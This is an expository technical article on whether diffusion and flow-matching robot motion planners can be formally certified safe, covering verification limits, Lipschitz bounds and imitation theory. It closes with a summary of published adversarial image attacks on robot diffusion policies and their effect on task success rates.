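# Safety guarantees for diffusion-based motion planners and other learned trajectory generators

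## How a diffusion planner produces a trajectory, and what a guarantee about one would say

A motion planner is a program that works out how a robot or vehicle should move from where it is to where it has to be. For decades, these programs searched a map for a path free of obstacles. Many newer planners are neural networks that learn from recorded motion. A large family of these, called *trajectory generators*, turns random numbers into a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions or motor commands. The main examples use diffusion or flow matching, two closely related techniques.

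These generators do well on average, but nobody has proved that a large one is safe for every input and every set of random numbers it might start from. Most claims in the literature on their safety are narrower or weaker, but easy to mistake for that guarantee. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know how a generator works and what a guarantee must specify.

### A robot, a post and two routes

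A small wheeled robot must reach a goal 4 m straight ahead, and a post stands halfway to it. The robot's centre must stay at least 0.5 m from the post's centre, a distance that allows for the width of both. A person has driven the robot to the goal 100 times, passing 1 m to the left of the post on 50 runs and 1 m to the right on the other 50. Each of these two routes is a *mode*, one of several distinct kinds of trajectory that suit the same scene. A plan is a list of 16 positions a quarter of a second apart, with two coordinates each, or 32 numbers in all.

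The simplest way to learn from these runs is to train a network that gives one answer per scene and to penalise the squared distance between that answer and what the driver did. For the sideways offset *a* when the robot is level with the post, with left as +1 and right as −1, the average penalty is ½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1. This is smallest at a = 0, the middle of the post. More demonstrations in the same proportions or a bigger network would not help, because a = 0 would still minimise the average penalty. *Motion Planning Diffusion*, by Carvalho, Le and colleagues, gives this averaging as the reason networks trained on squared error fit past motion plans badly, and *Hyper-DP3* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in robot manipulation to the same cause.

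A trajectory generator learns the distribution of demonstrated trajectories and samples one from it. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on an arm that pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. The diffusion model went left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run. Two older methods favoured one side, and another, which picked its actions one at a time, did not keep to either. On a physical version of the task, the diffusion model succeeded in 95% of trials, against 20% for the better of two older methods. The average improvement over 15 tasks from four benchmarks was 46.9%, and gains of this size explain why the approach spread so quickly.

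### Learning to remove noise

The standard recipe comes from image generation, where Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set it out. For the robot, let $x_0$ be one demonstrated plan of 32 numbers. Training picks a noise level $t$ between 1 and $T$, draws 32 independent standard normal numbers $\varepsilon$, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

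The fixed coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$ takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and is trained to estimate the noise $\varepsilon$ by minimizing the squared error $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$.

The loss is squared error again, so the network still averages, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the corrupted plan it is given. At high noise, these include both routes, and the estimate falls between them. At low noise, the corrupted plan is clearly closer to one route, and only demonstrations of that route contribute to the average.

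To generate a plan, the program draws $x_T$ at random and applies the network repeatedly. Each pass is a *denoising step*:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, and $z$ is fresh noise added at every step except the last. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps per image, which is too many for a robot that must react quickly.

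Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a shortcut, usually known as DDIM, that needs no retraining. Each step first estimates the clean plan and then puts back a smaller amount of the same estimated noise:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

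The program can also jump directly from level $t$ to a much lower level. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 levels and ran with 10 steps, which took 0.1 seconds on a single graphics card.

People call DDIM deterministic because its steps add no new randomness. The plan depends only on the starting noise, but different starting noise can send the robot round the other side of the post. For anyone attempting a proof, DDIM reduces the size of the *noise draw*, the full set of random numbers behind one trajectory. For the robot, the noise draw is 32 numbers with DDIM and 3,200 with the random version at 100 steps.

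Flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced, replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. In the form that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, use for a current robot model, training draws a straight line from a noise sample $\varepsilon$ to a demonstrated action sequence $A$:

$$A^\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A$$

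The network $v_\theta$ learns the velocity along that line, $A - \varepsilon$, again by squared error. Generation starts from noise at $\tau = 0$ and follows the learned velocity to $\tau = 1$ in steps of size $\delta$, a method that numerical analysts call forward Euler:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o)$$

where $o$ is the observation. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, take ten such steps; Yu and colleagues take four. Each training line is straight, but the network learns an average over all the lines that pass through a point, and that averaged flow generally bends. The number of steps therefore affects where a plan ends up.

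A calculation with a single number makes this visible. Keep only the sideways offset $a$ beside the post, with demonstrations at +1 and −1 in equal shares. The best possible velocity then has an exact formula, so training error plays no part:

$$v(a,\tau) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(\tau a/(1-\tau)^2\big) - a}{1-\tau}$$

Four Euler steps from a noise value of 0.5 go through 0.375, 0.305 and 0.425 and end at 1.00, which passes the post on the left. Four steps from 0.02 end at 0.22, inside the post. Every start within about 0.05 of zero ends in a collision, and a standard normal sample falls in that range about 4% of the time. With ten steps, the share of starts that collide drops to roughly one in 10,000. It does not reach zero, which is one drawback of fitting several modes with one continuous map.

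### Observations, guidance and replanning

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) began trajectory diffusion with Diffuser, a model that uses no camera images. Diffuser denoises all the states and actions of a plan together instead of predicting them one after another. After every denoising step, it overwrites the plan's first state with the robot's actual state, and it can overwrite the last state with the goal in the same way. Both ends of the plan are then exactly right by construction, and the network generates everything between them.

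Diffuser also brought in guidance. A separate function $J$ scores a plan, and each denoising step moves the plan's mean $\mu$ a little in the direction that raises the score:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu + \lambda\Sigma\nabla J(\mu),\ \Sigma\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the step's noise covariance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. In Diffuser $J$ is a network that predicts reward. Carvalho and colleagues use a cost for closeness to obstacles, and so can steer around objects that were absent in training. For the robot, $J$ could penalise any position within 0.5 m of the post. This makes collisions rarer, but it does not forbid them, because the push competes with the learned model and with the noise. A plan that runs exactly along the centre line gets no sideways push at all, since the penalty is the same on both sides.

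Diffusion Policy instead generates only actions and feeds camera images to the network as an extra input, a technique called conditioning. An encoder processes the images once, and every denoising step reuses the result. Black and colleagues condition on two or three camera images, a command in words and the robot's joint angles. In the system of Yu and colleagues, a model with 552 billion parameters reads the images and the command once per plan, and then a much smaller network carries out the four flow steps.

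A robot rarely follows a plan to its end. It executes the first few steps, observes its surroundings again and generates a new plan from new noise. Diffuser executes one action before replanning. Chi and colleagues found that eight suited most of their tasks, because executing fewer made the motion less consistent and executing more made the robot slow to react. Yu and colleagues execute eight commands out of 16 on one of their benchmarks. In the post example, the robot is already level with the post after eight of its 16 positions. After four it is still in front of the post, and the new plan could pass it on the other side, because the sampler does not link the two plans. The robot usually keeps to its route because it now stands to the left of the centre line, which changes its view.

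Computing a plan also takes time. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the robot keeps executing the old plan while the network prepares the next, so each new plan is based on a slightly outdated observation.

Robot arms are the main application today. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes an 860-million-parameter flow-matching component that issues joint and gripper commands 50 times per second, and *Rho* (2026) couples a similar component to a model that takes images and instructions as input. In driving, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a car's path in five flow steps, which take under 9 milliseconds of its 99-millisecond runtime. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that these steps turn random numbers into accelerations and curvatures, which a conversion step then turns into a path. Its successor, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2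 Super* (2026), has a diffusion-based decoder. NVIDIA offers the model for development work in data centres and expects smaller models distilled from it to run in production vehicles.

### Plan or executed motion

A claim that a diffusion planner is safe does not specify what is safe, in which cases, by what standard or with what certainty. Published guarantees differ on all four.

The generator outputs a plan, but the robot's actual motion also depends on its controller, wheel slip and the physics of the machine. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) models this motion as $s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i)$, where the next state depends on the current state and action, and places its safety constraints on the resulting states. A collision-free plan can still be impossible to drive. If the next position is directly to the robot's side,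 a wheeled robot cannot go straight there, and the path it takes instead may come closer to the post.

A guarantee about the plan extends to the executed motion only if there is also a bound on how far the controller strays from the plan. Suppose the plan stays at least 0.7 m from the post, and a separate proof shows that the controller never strays more than 0.2 m from the plan. Then the executed motion stays at least 0.5 m from the post.

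### Starts, observations, disturbances and noise

Every guarantee covers a set of cases, and its value depends largely on how big that set is. For the robot, a proof might cover all starting positions within 0.1 m of the marked one and any sideways slip up to 2 cm per step. Observations are harder to cover because nobody can write down the set of all images the camera might produce in that room. A proof therefore has to cover small changes to one given image or assume that something has already located the post correctly.

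Normal random numbers are unbounded, so a proof about every noise draw must cover every point of a 32-dimensional space. A proof can instead cover only draws within distance 8 of the origin, which leaves out fewer than one draw in a thousand. Another option is to fix the noise in advance, which makes the planner repeatable but removes the choice between routes.

The usual tool for handling whole sets of cases is the *reachable set*: all the states that a system can be in at a given time, over all allowed starts and disturbances. If $R_k$ is the set at step $k$, $\pi$ is the controller and $W$ is the set of allowed disturbances, then

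$$R_{k+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(x), w) : x \in R_k,\ w \in W \,\}$$

*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) states the aim as keeping every $R_k$ inside the safe region and the last one inside the goal region. Computing $R_k$ exactly is infeasible when a neural network controls the robot, so verification programs compute an *over-approximation*, a set that certainly contains $R_k$ and may be much larger. If this larger set avoids the post, the robot does too, but if it touches the post, the check is inconclusive. Having two routes makes an inconclusive result more likely, because any single box that contains both the left-hand and the right-hand plans also contains the post.

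### The specification

A specification is the precise condition a system must meet. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the logics in which engineers write such conditions, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A reasonable specification for the robot is that it always stays at least 0.5 m from the post during the four seconds and ends within 0.3 m of the goal. The second condition is needed because a robot that never moves satisfies the first.

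Signal Temporal Logic, one of the languages in that survey, also scores how well a trajectory meets its specification. A run that stays at least 1 m from the post and stops 0.1 m from the goal has margins of 0.5 m and 0.2 m, and its score is the smaller of them, 0.2. A negative score means a violation. The score measures only whether, and by how much, the trajectory meets the specification as written. If the formula places the post where the camera system reported it, a proof holds for that reported position, and the real post may be somewhere else.

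### How strong the claim is

A deterministic guarantee, the strongest kind, is a proof that the specification holds for every case in the stated set. A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that it holds with at least a stated probability, provided that new cases arise in the same way as those used to establish that probability. Conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from held-out trials, is one way to obtain such a guarantee. Measurement is weaker than either. Yu and colleagues report that their robot plugged in a charger in nine trials out of ten, which is useful evidence of ability but does not guarantee the outcome of another trial.

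Searching for failures also counts as measurement. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish verification from falsification, which searches for a case that violates the specification. Finding one proves that the specification can be violated, but a search can miss violations that exist. In the single-number calculation with ten steps, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 random draws would contain no collision, even though colliding draws exist.

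Here are four claims someone might make about the robot, each of which could appear in a paper under the word "safe".

| What the claim covers | Cases | Specification | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | One image, one start, all noise draws within distance 8 of the origin | 0.5 m from the post | Deterministic |
| The executed motion | One stored left-hand plan, all starts within 0.1 m, slip up to 2 cm per step | 0.5 m from the post, ends within 0.3 m of the goal | Deterministic |
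| The executed motion | New runs that arise in the same way as the test runs | Same | Holds with probability at least 99% |
| The executed motion | The 1,000 runs that took place | Same | Measured |

The claim about all noise draws for one image is narrow, but starting values near zero, like those in the calculation, are enough to make it false. The claim about a stored plan is within reach of present tools because it no longer involves the generator. The plan is a fixed list of numbers, and only a small controller remains to analyse. Proving more is difficult in practice because the generators are so large. Nath and colleagues put the limit of neural-network verification at a few hundred neurons, while motion generators often have millions of parameters.

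Classical sampling-based planners, as Carvalho and colleagues describe them, pick random configurations of the robot, test each one for collision and join the free ones into a path. Many are *probabilistically complete*, meaning that if a path exists, the chance of finding it approaches certainty as the search goes on. Like diffusion models, these planners use random numbers, but every path they return has passed a collision check, so unlucky samples can slow the search without making the returned path less safe. The check covers only the planned path, for one map and one start, and can miss collisions between the points it tests. It doesn't establish that the map is right or that the robot will follow the path.

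A developer can put the same check behind a diffusion planner and discard any plan that fails. The safety of an accepted plan then depends only on the check and the map. However, the developer gives up any assurance that an acceptable plan will arrive in time, so a robot already moving towards the post needs something safe to do if none does.

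## Theory: why a trajectory generator is hard to certify

A developer can check each plan as it arrives without analysing the generator. Certifying the generator itself is harder because the proof must also cover plans the generator has not yet produced. The two routes round the post already show part of the difficulty.

### One cloud of noise, two routes

In the single-number calculation, taking more steps made collisions rarer but never ruled them out, because the generator's output varies continuously with its noise. Gradually changing a noise draw that gives a left-hand plan into one that gives a right-hand plan also changes the plan continuously. With the start and goal fixed, at least one intermediate plan must hit the post. A generator that is continuous in its noise and uses both routes for the same observation therefore cannot be safe for every noise draw.

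The number of draws that fail depends on how sharply the plan changes with the noise. The usual measure of this sharpness is the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) proved in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that a function needs a large $L$ to turn Gaussian noise into well-separated modes.

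Their proof rests on an isoperimetric inequality, which gives the smallest border that can enclose a given amount of something. If noise draws are equally likely to lead left or right, some border separates the two groups, and the draws close to it produce plans between the routes. Mathematicians showed in the 1970s that a flat cut has the smallest border, a result that *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2023) uses to study image generators. Even a thin layer of noise along that cut has a probability of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, per unit of thickness. If demonstrators rarely travel between the routes, the generator has to stretch this layer very thinly across the gap.

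For two equally likely modes that each have a normal distribution with spread $s$, and whose centres lie a distance $d$ apart, the plans should have a density of only $e^{-d^2/(8s^2)}/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ at the midpoint. Dividing the density of the noise by the density of the plans gives the bound:

$$L \ \ge\ s\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d^2}{8s^2}\right)$$

The robot's routes are 2 m apart. Suppose that the drivers do not pass at exactly 1 m but scatter around it with a spread of 0.25 m. The exponent is then 4/(8 × 0.0625) = 8, and $L$ is at least 0.25 × e⁸, or about 745. Close to the border, two noise values 0.0004 apart give plans 20 cm apart. The result depends heavily on how tidy the demonstrations are:

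| Spread around each route | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 3.7 |
| 0.25 m | 745 |
| 0.2 m | 54,000 |
| 0.1 m | 5 × 10²⁰ |

A preference for one route lowers the bound only slightly. If nine drivers in ten go left, the bound for a spread of 0.25 m drops to about 328. The formula does not depend on the number of noise values, so the same bound applies to DDIM, which uses 32, and to the random sampler, which uses 3,200.

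These figures are for a generator that reproduces the demonstrations exactly. A smoother generator is possible, but it must put more plans in the gap. The forbidden strip beside the post is 1 m wide, and by the same theorem, a generator that uses both sides equally often must have a collision rate of at least roughly 0.4/$L$. The earlier calculation fits this bound well. With four steps, the map from noise to offset has a slope of about 11 at the centre, and about 4% of draws collide. With ten steps, the slope is about 4,500, and one draw in 10,000 collides.

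### A steep map made of gentle steps

A generator can have a large Lipschitz constant even if its network does not. Salmona and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 50,000 numbers drawn from two modes, 20 units apart and each with a spread of 1. Two of the models, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network, use their network once per sample. The autoencoder filled in the gap between the modes, and the adversarial network lost parts of the distribution. The third, a diffusion model, did neither, although its network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the adversarial network. They think this is probably because a diffusion model applies its network many times, so the stretching accumulates, but they did not measure the constant of the whole chain.

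For the robot, we can calculate the effect exactly. With a spread of 0.25 m, the slope of the ideal flow-matching velocity is at most 27 at every point and time. Yet following that velocity from pure noise to a finished plan stretches distances near the centre by a factor of 745. A developer who finds that the network is smooth has therefore learned little about how smooth the generator is.

All of this assumes that the generator produces both routes. Chi and colleagues saw their diffusion policy go both ways round the T-shaped block, but Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, did not see this with flow-matching policies on the same task. They drew many samples at the point where left and right are equivalent, and every trajectory went to the same side. Samples in two other ambiguous situations, a kitchen task and a tool-hanging task, did not form distinct groups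 either. Setting the noise to zero barely changed the success rates on the three tasks, which were 97%, 99% and 78%, compared with 97%, 99% and 80% with random noise. Some trained policies may therefore be much less steep in their noise than two-sided demonstrations would suggest, because they have learned only one side.

### One draw or the whole distribution

The theorem concerns how a plan responds to noise. It does not limit how quickly the plan changes with the camera image or the robot's position, and a generator can be sensitive to noise but not to these inputs, or the reverse.

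Suppose that the choice of route depends on one noise number $z$ and on the robot's sideways position $y$, in metres to the left of the centre line. The generator outputs the left-hand plan if $z + 2y > 0$ and the right-hand plan otherwise. For a robot on the centre line, the draw $z = -0.01$ gives the right-hand plan. If the robot is 1 cm further left, the same draw gives the left-hand plan, which is 2 m away from the right-hand plan at the post. The probability of going left rises only from 50% to 50.8%, because the plan changes only for draws between −0.02 and 0. If the generator chose the route from $z$ alone, its output would still jump just as abruptly as $z$ varied, but moving the robot would never switch the route for a given draw.

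Two kinds of robustness are at issue here. Write $g(z, o)$ for the plan that noise $z$ and observation $o$ produce. *Sample robustness* means that a fixed draw gives nearly the same plan when the observation changes slightly:

$$\|g(z,o) - g(z,o')\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } \|o-o'\| \le \delta$$

*Distribution robustness* means that the probabilities of the possible plans hardly change, regardless of which draw produces which plan. One measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example it is 0.008, so the distribution is robust even though some individual draws are not. Conversely, a generator that always outputs one plan and shifts it by 1 mm when the observation changes has excellent sample robustness, but the total variation distance between its old and new outputs is 1, the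 maximum, because the two plans are not identical.

A proof about a planner with stored noise needs sample robustness, or at least a check that every plan a draw could flip to is safe. Flipping from left to right is harmless if both plans are safe and the robot follows only one of them. It becomes dangerous when the robot replans close to the post and switches sides.

Robustness of the plan distribution is enough for a probabilistic guarantee. If the plan distributions for two observations are within a total variation distance of 0.008, and 1% of plans collide for the first observation, at most 1.8% collide for the second. But an increase of 0.8 percentage points would be far too large for a vehicle that may fail only once in millions of plans.

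Distribution robustness is also easy to obtain. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) add normal noise with spread $\sigma$ to the observation before the generator receives it. If the observation is a single state, moving that state by a distance $u$ then changes the probability of any event by at most $u/(2\sigma)$. With 10 cm of noise, a 1 cm movement changes it by at most 5 percentage points. This holds for any generator, however large, because the proof only uses the added noise. The drawback is that the robot plans as if it knew its position only to within about 10 cm. The result also gives no protection for a single fixed draw, and experiments on diffusion policies show that attackers can exploit this.

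### Bounds that grow while the true range shrinks

The simplest way to compute an over-approximation is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number.

A sampling step has the form $x + \delta\,v(x)$. If $\delta = 0.5$ and $v(x) = -x$, the step gives $x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, so values of $x$ between −1 and 1 produce results between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, without accounting for the fact that both contain the same $x$. It places the first term between −1 and 1 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5, so it bounds their sum between −1.5 and 1.5.

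| Steps | True range | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The computed width grows by 50% at each step, while the true width shrinks by 50%. After ten steps, the computed interval is about 58 times its original width. If the values were in metres, an obstacle 50 m away would make the check inconclusive, even though no actual value gets near it.

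Simplifying the formula first would solve the problem here, but a neural network can't be simplified this way. More precise methods, such as zonotopes and linear relaxation, track shared terms and would be exact in this example, but they lose precision wherever the network is nonlinear.

A general bound on steepness has a similar problem. Suppose a verifier can use only the fact that the velocity in the post example has a slope of at most 27 throughout. The standard estimate, Grönwall's inequality, then shows only that the whole flow stretches distances by at most a factor of e²⁷, or about 5 × 10¹¹, when the true factor is 745. Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* that statistical error bounds for flow matching also typically grow exponentially with the Lipschitz constant of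 the velocity, which may itself blow up near the end of the flow. They avoid the problem by analysing a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step.

Splitting the input set into smaller pieces and analysing each one tightens loose bounds. But halving the range of each of the robot's 32 noise numbers once produces more than four billion pieces. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes heuristics that split only where it helps most, but in the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially. When the analysis also covers the robot's motion, the bounds loosen further as the time horizon lengthens.

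### The size of the network in the proof

Exact methods avoid over-approximation, but they require too much computation for large networks. They work best on ReLU networks, in which each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula that a standard program can check quickly. However, a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations of on and off.

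*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that deciding whether such a network can violate a given property is NP-complete. A violating input is easy to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can find one, or rule one out, in a reasonable time for every network. This result concerns the worst case, and verifiers regularly settle questions about small networks. Exact analysis can still be slow even on a small network. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, while an approximate method covered 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds.

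A trajectory generator makes the problem larger because each denoising step adds another copy of the network. A small network with 1,000 hidden units and ten denoising steps counts as 10,000 units in a proof, and a proof about five successive plans must cover 50,000. The copies share their weights, which saves memory, but their units can switch on and off in different patterns. Many current generators are also transformers, whose attention and softmax operations are not piecewise linear. As Marzari and colleagues note, methods that rely on piecewise linearity do not carry over to them.

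### Unbounded noise and undefined images

Because normal noise is unbounded, a proof restricted to a ball of radius 8 leaves out just under 0.07% of the robot's draws. That is tolerable for one plan, but over 1,000 plans the chance that at least one draw falls outside the ball is about 50%. The developer can fix this by having the program discard any draw outside the ball and draw again. The proof then covers every draw the robot uses, and the distribution of plans barely changes.

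There is no comparable fix for images. Formal methods need a precise model of the system, as Manganaris and colleagues stress, and nobody can write one down for everything a camera might record. A guarantee for small changes to one photograph is too narrow, because most of the images it covers are the same photograph with faint noise, and it excludes what the camera would record if someone moved the post by 10 cm. Faster computers would not help, because the difficulty is in stating the theorem.

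### What theory guarantees about imitation

Theorists have made more progress on a different question: how closely a learned planner follows the people who demonstrated the task. Block and colleagues study demonstrations that pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, much like those of the robot. In their method the generator does not output bare commands. It outputs a sequence of small feedback controllers of the form

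$$u = \bar u + K(x - \bar x)$$

Each of these controllers issues the planned command $\bar u$ plus a correction proportional to the robot's deviation from the planned state $\bar x$. They hold the robot in a tube around the demonstrated path, so small errors die out instead of building up.

Suppose that a run consists of $H$ plans, one after another. In simplified form, their main theorem is

$$\max_t\ \Pr[\text{gap}_t > \varepsilon]\ \le\ H\,\gamma(\varepsilon) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Delta_h$$

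Here $\text{gap}_t$ is the difference at time $t$ between the robot and a demonstrator, with the two sets of runs paired to make this difference as small as possible. The function $\gamma(\varepsilon)$ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the generator's outputs for two observations that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The term $\Delta_h$ is the probability that the $h$-th plan differs noticeably from what the demonstrator would have done. Errors grow at most linearly with the number of plans, rather than exponentially.

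Suppose that the robot makes four plans per run, that $\varepsilon$ is 5 cm, and that the two kinds of error are 0.5% and 0.25% per plan. At any given moment, the probability that the robot is more than 5 cm from its paired demonstrator is then at most 3%. The collision risk also depends on how the demonstrators behaved. With a spread of 0.25 m around each route, they break the original rule by coming within 0.5 m of the post in about 2.3% of runs, and a perfect imitator would break it equally often. The theorem therefore guarantees only that, when level with the post, the robot is within 0.45 m of it in at most 5.3% of runs.

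The bound also applies to each moment separately, so adding it up over 16 positions gives an imitation error of up to 48% for the whole run. Block and colleagues also prove a bound for whole trajectories, but only for demonstrators whose choices depend on a limited stretch of the recent past.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The planner observes the robot's true state, or images from which it can recover that state.
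- The dynamics are smooth, and a procedure is available during training that finds stabilising controllers around every demonstration.
- New runs start from the same distribution of states as the demonstrations.
- The network is able to represent the ideal denoising function and can learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

Block and colleagues leave contact, where forces change abruptly, as an open problem. That excludes much of what robot arms do, including grasping and pushing. A diffusion network has a finite $\gamma$, but they warn that it can grow exponentially with the network's depth and become useless, so they add noise to the observations. In their quadrotor simulations, the method with feedback controllers and added noise learned more from one demonstration than a plain diffusion policy learned from ten.

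Imitation is less reliable without stabilising controllers, even when disturbances die out on their own and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that on some tasks of this kind, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The proof constructs two versions of the task that the demonstrations cannot distinguish, and any smooth policy that imitates the expert well makes the system unstable in one of them.

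That theorem does not cover diffusion policies or plans of several actions, and both did better than a plain network in the team's simulations. If the system itself may be unstable, however, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case. More varied demonstrations can help, because even simple imitation has limited error when the expert keeps the system stable and the recorded states are sufficiently spread out.

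Another line of theory relies on the stability of the robot itself. Goyal (2026) reports in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2025 that executing long enough stretches of a plan keeps errors from growing exponentially, provided that errors shrink at a fixed rate while the robot follows the plan blindly. Goyal tested this condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by slightly altering one action and measuring how the deviation changed. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the states in any set of trials. It clearly grew in 3% to 31% of states, and in most of the rest the change was too small to count. Replanning after every step rarely made errors shrink either. The experiment did not include the feedback controllers that Block and colleagues require, so it does not test their theorem, but it suggests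 that robots do not have this kind of stability automatically.

*Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (Lauzier, Girard and Ferland, 2025) derives stability bounds for a robot that starts to move before denoising has finished, along with a test based on how much the demonstrations vary. Stability does not guarantee safety, since a stable controller can still follow a path that runs into an obstacle.

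Results about the generator alone are even further from a safety guarantee. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the output of flow matching approaches the true data distribution as the number of examples grows, at a rate that depends on the data's effective dimension rather than the number of coordinates in each sample. They measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, the average distance samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If 1% of an otherwise safe planner's trajectories shifted by 1 m and hit the post, this average would be just 1 cm.

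### What a smaller generator would change

Three of these difficulties are fundamental, and making the generator smaller does not remove them. A continuous generator that uses both routes around the post for the same observation will produce some plans that hit it. A theorem about real camera images needs a definition of those images. Imitating demonstrators more closely cannot make a planner safer than they were.

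A generator with fewer steps would ease two practical problems, the growth of over-approximations and the number of network copies. A one-step generator needs only one copy of its network in the proof. But if it has to reproduce both routes with a spread of 0.25 m, that one network must do all the stretching, by a factor of 745, that a flow divides among many steps. In the experiments of Salmona and colleagues, networks that ran only once had trouble with this kind of stretching.

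Giving up the choice of route looks more promising. Pan and colleagues built a policy that uses two network passes and no random noise when it runs, and it matched flow-matching policies across their benchmarks. A proof about such a policy would not have to deal with noise, but it would still have to cover a range of observations, and the network would still have to be small enough for a verifier to handle. Verification would still be NP-complete, but that matters less for a network with a few hundred units, which current tools can often analyse.

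None of these results proves that safety cannot be certified. The argument about the two routes applies when every plan the generator produces goes straight to the robot. If a program discards plans that hit the post, the accepted plans no longer vary continuously with the noise, so the argument no longer applies to them. The exponential bounds reflect worst cases or loose methods of calculation, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse than these bounds suggest.

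## Attack experiments on diffusion policies

Researchers test a particular trained generator by deliberately altering its camera images and observing what the robot does. These experiments are a form of falsification, a search for failures, and most of them count failed tasks rather than collisions.

### Small changes to the camera image

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, attacked the policies that Chi and colleagues had released. These were 20 trained networks for six simulated tasks, half of them transformers and half convolutional networks. The attack, DP-Attacker, could change each pixel by at most 3% of its full range, which is hard to see. The team ran 50 trials per condition and compared optimised changes with random noise of the same size. These are the success rates on four of the tasks, with the most damaging version of the attack in the last column:

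| Task | Network | No attack | Random noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can | Transformer | 92% | 88% | 0% |
| Move a can | Convolutional | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | Transformer | 92% | 82% | 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | Convolutional | 94% | 94% | 38% |
| Hang a tool | Transformer | 86% | 82% | 0% |
| Hang a tool | Convolutional | 80% | 72% | 0% |
| Lift a block | Transformer | 100% | 100% | 2% |
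| Lift a block | Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random noise does little because its effects mostly cancel. A colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, the size in most of these tasks, contains 21,168 numbers. If each number could push the robot's action slightly left or right, random pushes would add up to about √21,168, or 145, times the effect of one, while pushes in the same direction would add up to 21,168 times that effect. Real networks are more complicated, but the calculation shows why testing with random noise reveals little about the worst case.

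Some of the attacks did not react to what the robot was doing. A single alteration, computed in advance and added to every frame, cut the transformer's success at fitting the nut from 92% to zero. Another attack placed a tile with an optimised pattern on the simulated table, covering about 5% of the image. This cut the convolutional network's success at moving the can from 98% to 16%, while a tile with a random pattern cut it only to 90%. In the tool-hanging task, however, the random tile cut the transformer's success from 86% to 12% and the optimised tile cut it to 2%, so optimising the pattern added little.

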